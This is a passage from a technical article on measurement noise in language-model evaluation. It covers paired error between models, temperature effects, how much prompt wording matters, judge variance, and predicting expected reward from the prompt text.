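A paired error belongs to a pair of models, so a ranking can't in general show one error bar per model. Two versions of the same model may agree on nearly every question, while each often disagrees with a third model. Wang's all-pairs design measures how much this matters in practice by calculating the paired variance and its components for every pair of models on a benchmark, using millions of scores on individual questions. The plots leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors,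 since it is already clear which of those models is better.

On benchmarks with rewards of 0 or 1, the total paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This is half the variance expected for two unrelated models. Readers can use this formula to judge a gap in a published table without seeing the data. On 500 questions with scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.4 points to be significant.

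For typical pairs, sampling also contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 responses per question, the between-prompt part of the standard error was usually less than half the within-prompt part, or less than a quarter in terms of variance.

A between-prompt component this small is easy to overestimate. Wang checked the small-K correction by drawing five of the 1,000 responses for each question and comparing the estimates with those from the full set. Without the correction, the typical error in the paired between-prompt variance was 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

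Averaging helps most when the models being compared are very similar. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Run B scored higher than run A throughout, but an unpaired test found no significant difference. In a paired test, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each question's scores over five consecutive saved versions of the models raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. Wang's online summary for the benchmark gives a typical between-prompt error of 1.8 points for one model and 0.22 for the difference between two. The total error for the difference is 1.9 points, almost all of it from sampling, so averaging 36 responses per task would reduce it to about 0.4. These figures treat the tasks as independent, and Wang notes that correcting for related tasks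 might increase the errors.

### CRUXEval at two temperatures

As the first section mentioned, questions contributed most of the noise in Wang's comparisons on CRUXEval at T = 0.2, and sampling contributed most at T = 0.8. The pages *model CRUXEval output T0.2* and *model CRUXEval output T0.8* give the figures for single models that had to predict what a short program outputs. Scores are in per cent and standard errors in percentage points:

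| Model | Score, T = 0.2 | Between | Within | Score, T = 0.8 | Between | Within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 1.6 | 0.34 | 68.0 | 1.6 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 47.5 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| Code Llama 34B | 42.4 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.3 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Code Llama 34B, reasoning first | 43.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 42.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

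Each model's total error changed by at most 0.1 points between the two temperatures, but the share due to differences between prompts changed considerably. For Code Llama answering directly, that share fell from about 88% to 68%.

For nearly all these models, the between-prompt part is larger at both temperatures. Pairing explains why this differs from the paired result. Comparing two models like Code Llama multiplies the within-prompt error by the square root of 2, to 0.83 points at T = 0.2 and 1.37 at T = 0.8. If the paired total is still about 1.7, as Wang's rule predicts, the between-prompt part is about 1.5 points at the lower temperature and 1.0 at the higher one. Sampling is therefore the larger source of error in the comparison at T = 0.8, though not in either model's own score.

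Reasoning before answering keeps the within-prompt noise high even at a low temperature. At T = 0.2, reasoning raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's within-prompt error from 0.42 to 0.93. On the companion task of finding an input that produces a given output, *model CRUXEval input T0.2* shows a rise from 0.58 to 1.2. A longer response has more places where a random draw can change the outcome, so lowering the temperature does less to make scores repeatable for models that reason at length.

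### The Beta model

Wang explains the p(1 − p) rule with a simple model of how success rates vary from question to question. Write u for the success rate on one question and p for its average over all questions. The model assumes that u follows a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which has the density

$$f(u) \propto u^{p-1}(1-u)^{-p}$$

Both exponents are negative, so the success rates cluster near 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, about 41% of questions have a success rate below 10% or above 90%, compared with 20% if the rates were spread evenly.

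For this distribution, the average of u is p and the average of u² is p(p + 1)/2. The average within-prompt variance is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[u(1-u)] = p - \frac{p(p+1)}{2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

Suppose two models have the same success rate on every question but draw their responses independently. Their expected rewards never differ, so the paired between-prompt variance is zero. The two within-prompt variances add up to p(1 − p), the value given by the rule.

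The assumption of identical success rates is too strong. The Beta model also implies that a single language model's variance splits evenly between the two parts, but Code Llama's between-prompt share was 88% at T = 0.2. At low temperatures, each language model therefore has less sampling noise than the Beta model predicts, and the difference must come from the language models disagreeing about which questions they can solve. This is possibly because lowering the temperature makes each one consistently right or consistently wrong on a question it used to get right half the time. If this happens independently in two language models, they still disagree on half of such questions, so the total stays the same. The total would fall to zero if both always changed in the same direction.

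Wang found that the Beta family fits the measured success rates well. Better models tend to have rates more concentrated near 0 and 1, while very weak ones usually have a single peak. The fit improves if it allows some questions to have a success rate of exactly zero for every model. Every model in Wang's data failed the same 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the same 39% of those in a harder set called SWE-bench Pro. If a model scores 40% overall and a fifth of the questions are impossible, it solves half of the rest, and the predicted paired variance falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

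The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a model near chance level guesses on every question. With four options, its success rate on each question is 0.25, and the paired variance is 2p(1 − p), or 0.375, which is twice what the rule gives. Two entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were also exceptions because they came from one system that applied a fixed filter to its responses instead of drawing new ones. Llama models run on the serving program vLLM were more repeatable than they should have been, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. Distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, tended to have fewer success rates near 0 and 1 than other models with the same score.

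### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against running a benchmark at T = 0 to avoid sampling noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. One reason is that setting T = 0 can shift variance from the part that averaging can remove to the part that it can't, as shown earlier. The other is that it can change the score itself.

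In Miller's second example, the success rates on true/false questions at T = 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the expected score is 67%. At T = 0, the model is always right on the three quarters of questions where its success rate was above one half and always wrong on the rest, so the expected score rises to 75%. The between-prompt variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Scores can move in different directions for different models as temperature rises. Wang reports HumanEval results on two pages, both named *model human eval*, one for T = 0.7 and one for T = 1. Qwen3-32B scored 87.5% at the lower temperature and 80.3% at the higher one, while Gemma 3 27B scored 86.5% and 87.0%. Qwen leads by one point at T = 0.7 and trails by almost seven at T = 1. The T = 1 page has only three responses per question for each model, but the sampling noise on Qwen's drop is about 1.5 points,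 too little to explain a fall of 7.

Collecting more responses can't settle which of these rankings is right, because each ranking is an accurate answer to a different question. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) formally distinguishes noise from the effect of a chosen temperature. Noise from items and repeated runs shrinks as a researcher adds more items and runs. The effect of temperature shrinks only if the researcher averages over several temperatures. Otherwise, the researcher should report it as a separate sensitivity.

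Wang adds that a low temperature or a fixed random seed makes scores repeatable only as long as the model stays exactly the same. A small update can switch the model from a narrowly selected correct answer to a wrong one, which changes the score on that question from 1 to 0. Fixing the seed at least leaves the expected score unchanged, as averaging does.

Testing at T = 0 still makes sense when people will use the model at that temperature. The score then measures the behavior they will see, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

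### When the average is the wrong thing to measure

Averaging over K responses estimates the expected reward precisely, but Wang gives several cases in which a higher expected reward doesn't mean a better final answer. Suppose model A answers each question correctly 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time. If users take a majority vote over many responses, both models approach 100% accuracy.

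The ranking can also reverse. Suppose model A solves each question 10% of the time, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B's expected score is 50% against A's 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A will eventually solve every question through repeated attempts, while B will stay at 50%. Wang warns that post-training can raise average accuracy while reducing diversity in this way. He therefore recommends averaging mainly for controlled experiments, such as tests of a new model architecture, where the change isn't aimed at the benchmark and is unlikely to make responses much more or less concentrated.

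Averaging over enough responses also makes very small differences statistically significant. If model A gets each of 100 true/false questions right 60% of the time and model B 61%, one response per question leaves a standard error of 7 points on the difference, which is too large to detect the gap. Enough responses per question will establish the one-point gap on those questions, but they won't show whether it is large enough to matter.

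## How much of the difference comes from prompt wording

When a response looks better after a change of wording, the difference may come only from random sampling. Researchers can measure the effect of the wording or the system prompt by keeping the question fixed and sampling many responses with each version.

### How many responses it takes

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time with one wording and 55% of the time with another. The standard formula for the number of responses needed per wording is

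$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\big]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

The 2.8 in Miller's formula is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for detecting the difference 80% of the time. The square brackets contain the two within-prompt variances.

Few people collect that many responses. With ten responses per wording, the worse wording gets the higher score about a third of the time. With 100, this still happens more than a fifth of the time, and the test detects the difference in only about 11% of cases. Larger differences are much easier to detect, and distinguishing a 60% success rate from 50% takes about 385 responses per wording. Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes about 430, even though the gap is half as large, because responses vary less when the success rate is close to 100%.

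Trying many wordings makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If ten wordings all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 100 responses, the best will score about 58% on average. Reporting only that score would suggest an eight-point improvement that doesn't exist.

Running an unchanged prompt again helps show how much results vary without any change in wording. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, reports two such checks with GPT-4o mini. On 30 competition maths problems, the model solved four in one run and three in the next. On 42 instruction-following tasks, repeating the prompt changed one outcome. In the main run, which started from a different prompt, an edited prompt changed ten. The edit therefore seems to have had a real effect, but six outcomes improved and four got worse, a split that would often occur if each change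 were equally likely to be for better or worse.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) uses the same control. It measures how often an answer changes after a rewording and subtracts how often it changes when the original prompt is repeated. This has a blind spot if "change" means a switch between right and wrong. Write p for the success rate with the original wording and q for the rate with the new one. The difference between the two rates of change is

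$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

One way to estimate the effect of wording is to measure how often the outcome changes between success and failure when the prompt is reworded, then subtract how often it changes when the original prompt is repeated. If the original wording's success rate, $p$, is 0.5, the difference is zero even if the new wording's success rate, $q$, is 0.9. Repeating both prompts and subtracting the average of their two change rates avoids this problem, because the difference is then $(q-p)^2$.

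### Prompts, models and chance in a creative task

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, the study by Haase and colleagues mentioned in the first section, collected enough responses to separate these effects. Twelve models listed uses for a plastic bottle in response to ten different prompts, 100 times each. An automated scorer rated every idea for originality from 1 to 5, and a response's originality was the average over its ideas. Fluency was the number of ideas. The variance divides up as follows:

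| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompts strongly affected how original the ideas were but had very little effect on how many there were, which isn't surprising because none of the prompts asked for more ideas. The originality score is also an average over about 48 ideas per response, which removes some of the sampling noise before the analysis.

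Most people use one model at a time, so the variance between models doesn't affect them. If we exclude it, the prompt and its combination with the model account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in fluency. Haase and colleagues suggest that a user who dislikes a response could generate another instead of rewriting the prompt, but their figures support this more for fluency than for originality.

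The 36.4% is also a poor guide to the effect of small changes in phrasing. The three prompts that raised originality all included some request for it. One began "You are the most creative person on the planet", another included an instruction to be bold and weird, and the third included an instruction to avoid generic ideas. Four others were the basic prompt with minor changes, such as rephrasing, reordering or typing errors, and they scored about the same as the original. Giving an example or asking for step-by-step thinking didn't help significantly either.

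The effect of the "most creative person" prompt varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 ranked first with it but fell as low as 11th with other prompts, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second. Such personas seem to help less with factual questions. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model it was a world-class expert didn't reliably improve its accuracy on difficult academic tests, although personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often reduced accuracy.

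The study doesn't isolate temperature. Each model ran with its provider's default settings, so differences in temperature between providers count as differences between models. All the responses are about a single object, so another task could give quite different shares.

### Effects that cancel across questions

Changing a prompt's wording can have a large effect on individual questions and almost none on the average across questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 very difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times with each wording. One wording began "Please answer the following question" and another began "I order you to answer the following question".

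For GPT-4o, the success rate on one question differed by 61 percentage points between these two wordings, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. The report lists the ten largest differences each way without correcting for the number of questions tested. After a strict correction for 198 tests, 17 of those 20 differences are still significant. That count may be too high because it assumes the 100 responses are independent, and the runs were at T = 0, where responses differ only through effects such as server batching.

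Over the whole set, the two wordings did about equally well. Meincke and colleagues compared how many questions each model got right in at least 51, 90 or all 100 of its attempts. Only one of the six comparisons was significant, a gap of 6.6 points for GPT-4o mini at the 51-attempt threshold. Removing the instructions about answer format had a clearer effect, lowering the share of questions that GPT-4o always got right by 8.6 points. A later report from the same group, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern for threats and offers of a tip, which had no meaningful effect overall but caused large, unpredictable swings on individual questions.

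This cancellation is a problem for software that searches for a better system prompt. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which one model writes candidate system prompts and learns from how well a second, frozen model answers questions with each. The first model therefore needs to tell good system prompts from bad ones.

Take one question and S system prompts, where the success rate with system prompt s is $p_s$ and the average of these rates is $\bar p$. The frozen model gives K responses with each system prompt. The expected variance of the observed scores is

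$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)] = \frac{S-1}{S^2}\sum_s \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{K} + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (p_s - \bar p)^2$$

Sampling noise shrinks as K, the number of responses per system prompt, grows, but the real variance between system prompts does not. Suppose 16 system prompts have success rates near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With two responses each, the noise term is 0.117 and the real variance is 0.0025, so noise makes up about 98% of the variance the learner sees. It would take about 94 responses per system prompt to make the two terms equal.

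Gao and colleagues measured the differences between 16 system prompts and the noise, using 128 responses per question at T = 0.6. The differences between prompts were larger than the noise on tasks from the training set of IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, but smaller on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Consistent with this, training with the full question set raised accuracy on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.5%, but on AIME 2025 only from 47.0% to 47.2%.

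Training on a single AIME problem raised the score on that problem. In ten such experiments, the score rose more on problems where the system prompt made more difference. But training on all 30 problems together failed, even though they included the ones that had worked individually.

Averaging over more questions reduces the noise, but it can also erase the differences between system prompts. Suppose system prompt A solves one problem 70% of the time and another 50% of the time, while B does the reverse. Either problem alone shows a gap of 20 points, but both system prompts average 60% over the pair. For N questions, the ratio of real variance to noise is approximately

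$$\frac{K\,\big[v + (N-1)\,c\big]}{w}$$

Here v is the average variance between system prompts on one question, w is the average within-prompt variance, and c is the average covariance between two questions. c is positive if a system prompt that helps with one question tends to help with others.

On AIME, the ratio fell as Gao and colleagues added questions while keeping K fixed. This implies that c is negative, meaning that system prompts that helped with some problems tended to hurt on others. On IFBench, the ratio stayed constant, which by this formula means that c is about zero. The researchers conclude that the same system prompts work well across IFBench's questions, but in that case the formula predicts a rising ratio. The training result is better evidence for their conclusion, since the learned system prompts also helped with types of instruction that weren't in the training set.

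The remedy in *p1* is to train on fewer questions. The method estimates the real variance between system prompts for every possible small subset, usually of two questions, and keeps the subset where it is largest. It subtracts the sampling noise first, because it would otherwise favour questions with success rates near 50%, where noise is greatest. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B in per cent on four later competitions:

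| Questions used in training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Second pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| One (problem 25) | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

The system prompt found with the best pair of problems raised the score on all four by 1.5 to 7.9 points, and it also helped a larger model from the same family. It instructed the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts, and contained little about particular problems, so two problems were plausibly enough to find a generally useful prompt.

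The gains depend heavily on which questions the method selects. A second pair gave less than half the improvement on AIME 2025, and training on a single problem could make the model worse on the others. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added only 1.4 points on AIME 2025 and slightly lowered the score on the last competition. On IFBench, training on fewer questions lowered the score, from 39.5% with all 64 questions to 37.4% with 16 and 35.4% with one.

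### When another model does the grading

In many evaluations a second language model, called a judge, scores the responses. The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt can also affect the score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* introduces a framework that Messing calls total evaluation error. The framework estimates the variance due to each choice and to combinations of choices, then predicts the standard error of the average score under other designs, such as one with more judges and fewer repeats.

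One test used 141 responses from four models to prompts from a safety benchmark. Three judges rated whether each response was safe, using five wordings of their instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Judges' disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording added 12.4%. The wording on its own and repeated sampling each contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature had a negligible effect.

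Repeated sampling contributes so little because these shares describe the variance of an average over 141 responses. Noise in single ratings was substantial, but it largely averages out. A judge that is consistently too strict shifts all the ratings in the same direction, so adding more responses doesn't help. In Messing's projections, using three judges and three wordings once each would cut the standard error by 49%, with nine times as many ratings as a single judge and wording. Running all five wordings eight times with the three judges would take 120 times as many ratings and reduce the error by only another 5%.

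A program can grade a multiple-choice test such as MMLU by checking the letter the model chose, so no judge is needed. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the effects of wording together accounted for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

The framework can't show which judge is right. Three judges with the same bias would agree and produce a small estimated error, so researchers still need human ratings or questions with known answers.

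### Choosing a temperature by reliability

Temperature may matter little for an average over many items, but it matters more when the aim is to detect a small effect. In an A/B test, a company shows some users one version of a page and other users another, then compares what they do. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, examine when language models could stand in for those users. They propose choosing the temperature that maximises a reliability ratio:

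$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid X)}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid X) + \sigma^2/K}$$

Here X is a simulated user's characteristics, θ is the model's expected response given those characteristics and the version shown, and σ² is the variance of individual responses around θ. The numerator measures how much θ varies among users with the same characteristics, for example because they saw different versions. The ratio has the same form as the reliability formula in the previous section.

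Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, noise shrinks the estimated effect to R times its true size. Researchers first use human data to learn how the model's responses relate to real behaviour, and noisy responses make that relationship look weaker than it is. If R is 0.25, an effect of 4 points will look like 1 point, no matter how many users the test simulates.

A toy calculation shows why an intermediate temperature can be best. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a simulated user would click on a headline. The logit for "yes" is 1 below the logit for "no" with headline A and 2 below it with headline B. Half the simulated users see headline A and half see headline B.

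| T | A: clicks | B: clicks | R for K = 1 | R for K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.8% | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 19% | 5.4% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 38% | 27% | 0.01 | 0.12 |

At low temperatures the model almost always answers "no" to both headlines, so there is little difference to detect. At high temperatures both rates approach 50% and the noise grows. Persson and colleagues point out that a larger K allows a higher temperature at the same reliability. But R peaks at the same temperature for every K, because that temperature has the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

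R can be high even when the effect is the wrong size. If "yes" were slightly more likely than "no" for A and slightly less likely for B, R would reach its maximum of 1 at T = 0, where every user clicks on A and nobody clicks on B. The human data would then be needed to correct a greatly exaggerated effect.

The paper's experiment used only T = 0.7, so it doesn't test the temperature rule. GPT-4o mini predicted click rates for headlines from 417 real A/B tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Its raw predictions, averaged over ten responses per headline, recovered 39% of the effect on real readers. The two more flexible corrections based on human data raised this to 62% and 68%, and the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

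### Why the shares disagree

Published estimates of how much wording matters range from almost nothing to about half of the variance:

| Study | Wordings compared | Quantity | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Ten creative prompts | Originality of a response | 36% |
| Haase and colleagues | The same ten | Number of ideas in a response | 4% |
| *Brittlebench*, open models | Typos, extra symbols, paraphrases and others | Correctness of an answer | About half, including any sampling noise |
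| Messing, MMLU | Four versions of the instructions | Average accuracy | 2.7% |
| Messing, safety | Five versions of the judge's instructions | Average safety rating | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% in combination with the judge |

These figures don't contradict one another, because a share depends on the design of a study as well as on the model.

The measured effect of wording depends partly on which wordings are tested. If a fraction f of the wordings raises the score by d and the others have no effect, the variance between wordings is f(1 − f)d². This is 0.09d² if one wording in ten helps and 0.25d² if half of them do, even though each helpful wording raises the score by the same amount. A single faulty wording can also change the result substantially. Messing left out a fifth version of the MMLU instructions because it didn't ask for a letter, and the program cut off many of the responses before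 they reached an answer. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

*Brittlebench* deliberately includes wordings that make questions harder to read. Typing errors and similar changes lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points in the worst case for each model, while paraphrases lowered it by about a point or less for most models. The study also has only one response per question and wording, so it can't separate the effect of a wording from chance. *Brittlebench* therefore describes its estimate of the share due to wording as an upper bound. For commercial models, the share was lower but still above 25%.

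The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of wordings. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had the same seven models score the same 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on several measures, with a fixed prompt for each measure. Differences between the transcripts explained 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 4% of the variance in scores for the proportion of specific words, which the models had to count by a fixed rule.

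The share of variance explained by wording also depends on whether the researcher is studying a single response or an average. Suppose the variance is 0.0004 between wordings, 0.05 between questions and 0.10 between responses to the same prompt. For a single response, wording explains 0.3% of the total. For an average over 1,000 questions, each answered once with the same wording, the question and response variances are divided by 1,000 but the wording variance stays the same, so wording explains 73%.

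Temperature also changes how much of the variance wording explains, as it did for differences between questions. Suppose a model picks one of two answers with a single token, and its chance of being right at T = 1 is 55% with one wording and 45% with another. Wording explains 1% of the variance at T = 1, about 15% at T = 0.25 and all of it at T = 0, where the model is always right with the first wording and always wrong with the second. This may partly explain the 60-point swings that Meincke and colleagues saw at T = 0. The polite wording could have caused them without changing the model's probabilities very much.

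A study that measures the effects of wording and chance at different temperatures can therefore get almost any ratio between them. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) had twelve models answer ten questions from an international survey of values. For the models they ran themselves, they compared 30 system prompts at T = 0 and repeated one of them ten times at T = 1. They then added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the standard deviation between models. The result was above 1 for 42% of model-question pairs, so they warn against reading much into one model's apparent cultural position. They acknowledge that adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise. If each is 0.6 times the standard deviation between models, the sum is 1.2 times, but independent sources of noise would combine to only 0.85 times.

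If studies reported each variance on the scale of the score, along with the wordings and temperature used, readers could calculate the share due to wording in their own case. A reader who has already chosen a model could leave out the variance between models, and one who plans to average ten responses could divide the sampling variance by ten.

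## Predicting expected reward from the prompt alone

If some prompts reliably get better responses than others, a prompt's expected reward may be predictable from its text, before the model responds. A service with several models could then send each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well, or to a cheap model when an expensive one would do no better.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether expected reward can be predicted from the prompt alone, and they saw two reasons to doubt it. First, a model's responses might vary so erratically with the details of a prompt that no simple rule could predict their average reward. Second, most reward models learn only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so their training doesn't determine how scores compare between prompts.

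### The experiment

The team drew 4,000 prompts at random from open-perfectblend, a public collection of training data. A quarter came from each of four categories: coding, maths, instruction following and general chat. Five open models answered them: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion, and the first Gemma with 7 billion. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each model wrote 32 responses to each prompt at T = 1, which makes 640,000 responses.
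2. Three small reward models (OpenAssistant-RM, GRM-2B-RM and InternLM-RM) scored the responses. All three came from Bradley–Terry training.
3. For each prompt, language model and reward model, the team averaged the 32 scores to estimate the expected reward.
4. An off-the-shelf embedding model turned each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers.
5. For each pairing of a language model with a reward model, the team fitted a ridge regression to half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

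The regression predicts the reward by multiplying each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Fitting it means choosing weights that make the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights to keep the formula from memorising the training prompts. Once fitted, the regression can predict the reward from the prompt alone.

### How much of the variation it predicts

The measure of success is R², the share of the variance in the test prompts' average rewards that the predictions explain:

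$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the predictions}}{\text{variance of the average rewards}}$$

Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the overall mean for every prompt gives 0. The table shows the lowest and highest values among the five language models:

| Prompts | OpenAssistant-RM | GRM-2B-RM | InternLM-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
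| Coding | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Maths | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Instruction following | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| General chat | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

Hasanaliyev and colleagues describe this as predicting expected reward "with high fidelity", which seems generous. The median R² over all prompts is 0.39, which makes the typical error only 22% smaller than guessing the mean every time would. The best value, 0.59, makes it 36% smaller. This is still a notable result for a linear formula on a general-purpose embedding, since the embedding model had no information about any of the five language models.

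A negative R² means the predictions were worse than guessing the category's average. The lowest value, −0.21, is for Llama 3.1 8B on maths prompts scored by GRM-2B-RM. R² over all prompts for the same pair is 0.45, because a formula can do well overall just by telling the categories apart. Suppose expected rewards average 0 in one category and 4 in another, with a variance of 1 inside each, so that the total variance is 5. A formula that only recognises the category explains 4 of that 5, which gives an overall R² of 0.8 even though its R² inside each category is zero. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that GRM-2B-RM's scores for maths and instruction following are bunched together relative to its full range. This leaves little variation to predict within those categories.

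### The highest R² that noisy targets allow

Some of the error comes from the targets. An average of 32 sampled rewards differs by chance from the true expected reward, and nothing in the prompt can predict that difference. Even a perfect predictor would miss by that difference, so the highest attainable R² is the reliability of an average of K responses, from the section on sampling noise:

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{V_{\text{between}} + V_{\text{within}}/K}$$

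It depends on the between-prompt share of the variance as follows:

| Between-prompt share | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Dividing a measured R² by the ceiling gives the share of the real differences between prompts that the formula explains. For Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAssistant-RM, the measured R² is 0.54, and the corrected value is 0.56 if half of the reward variance is between prompts, or 0.69 if a tenth is. Noise would explain the whole gap between 0.54 and 1 only if about 3.5% of the variance were between prompts.

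Hasanaliyev and colleagues don't report within-prompt variances, so the exact ceiling for their data is unknown. In a later study of other reward models, described below, the between-prompt share was between 34% and 65%, which would put the ceiling at 0.94 or higher for K = 32. Noise is therefore probably a minor problem for the overall figures. It could matter more within a category whose prompts all have similar expected rewards, but it can't explain the negative values, because dividing a negative number by the ceiling leaves it negative.

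A shortage of training prompts is a more likely cause of the low scores. The formula has 1,024 weights and only 2,000 prompts to learn them from. In ordinary linear regression, the extra error from limited training data is roughly

$$\frac{d\,\big(U + V_{\text{within}}/K\big)}{N}$$

where d is the number of weights, N is the number of training prompts and U is the part of the between-prompt variance that no setting of the weights could explain. For a fixed total of N × K responses, this is smallest at K = 1. With $V_{\text{within}}$ = 0.5 and U = 0.25, one response to each of 64,000 prompts gives about an eleventh of the extra error that 32 responses to each of 2,000 prompts give. The penalty on large weights narrows the gap, but where new prompts are cheap, training on many prompts with few responses each is usually the better use of a budget. The test prompts still need many responses each,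 because the ceiling on the measured R² depends on them.

### Are the differences between prompts real?

Suppose two reward models differ only in that the second adds to every score an amount c(x) that depends on the prompt x:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$$

Bradley–Terry training uses only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't favour one reward model over another when those differences are identical. In the earlier example of the tides and the limerick, the expected rewards were 6 and 4. Adding 5 to the score of every limerick changes them to 6 and 9 and raises the between-prompt share of the variance from 22% to 39%, but the differences between limericks stay the same.

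An arbitrary offset in the reward model's scores can raise or lower R². It raises R² if it depends on the topic, because the embedding can then predict it easily, and lowers R² if it is effectively random from prompt to prompt. A high R² might therefore mean only that the formula predicts this offset.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues accept the theoretical point and present their work as mainly empirical. They offer two reasons, which they call speculation, why real reward models might use a common scale anyway. First, training data usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a single scale may help the reward model generalise across prompts. Second, some responses, such as refusals, may get low scores whatever the prompt, which would anchor the bottom of the scale.

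*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compares reward models' scores with human ratings of the same responses. On the HelpSteer prompts, the between-prompt share was 45–65% for 18 scoring models and 26% for the human ratings. On the HelpSteer2 prompts, it was 34–64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Disagreement among raters adds noise to the human ratings, which lowers their between-prompt share. Correcting for this raises the HelpSteer figure to 32–42%, but the HelpSteer2 figure stays near zero. Reward models evidently exaggerate how much prompts differ in response quality, at least as these raters judged it.

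Some of the differences between prompts are real, though. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 1,512 HelpSteer responses and kept the 30% with the highest reward-model scores, as someone might do to build a training set. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, which removes any offset between prompts but preserves the ranking within each one. Raters had scored the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses selected before the subtraction averaged 3.20–3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. After the subtraction, the average fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. If the differences between prompts were pure artefact, removing them should not have lowered helpfulness.

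A reward model can also learn the offset fairly directly from human ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on ratings instead of comparisons. In one version, the training also pushed each prompt's average score towards the average human rating, while in another it ignored the averages. The version that ignored the averages was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower.

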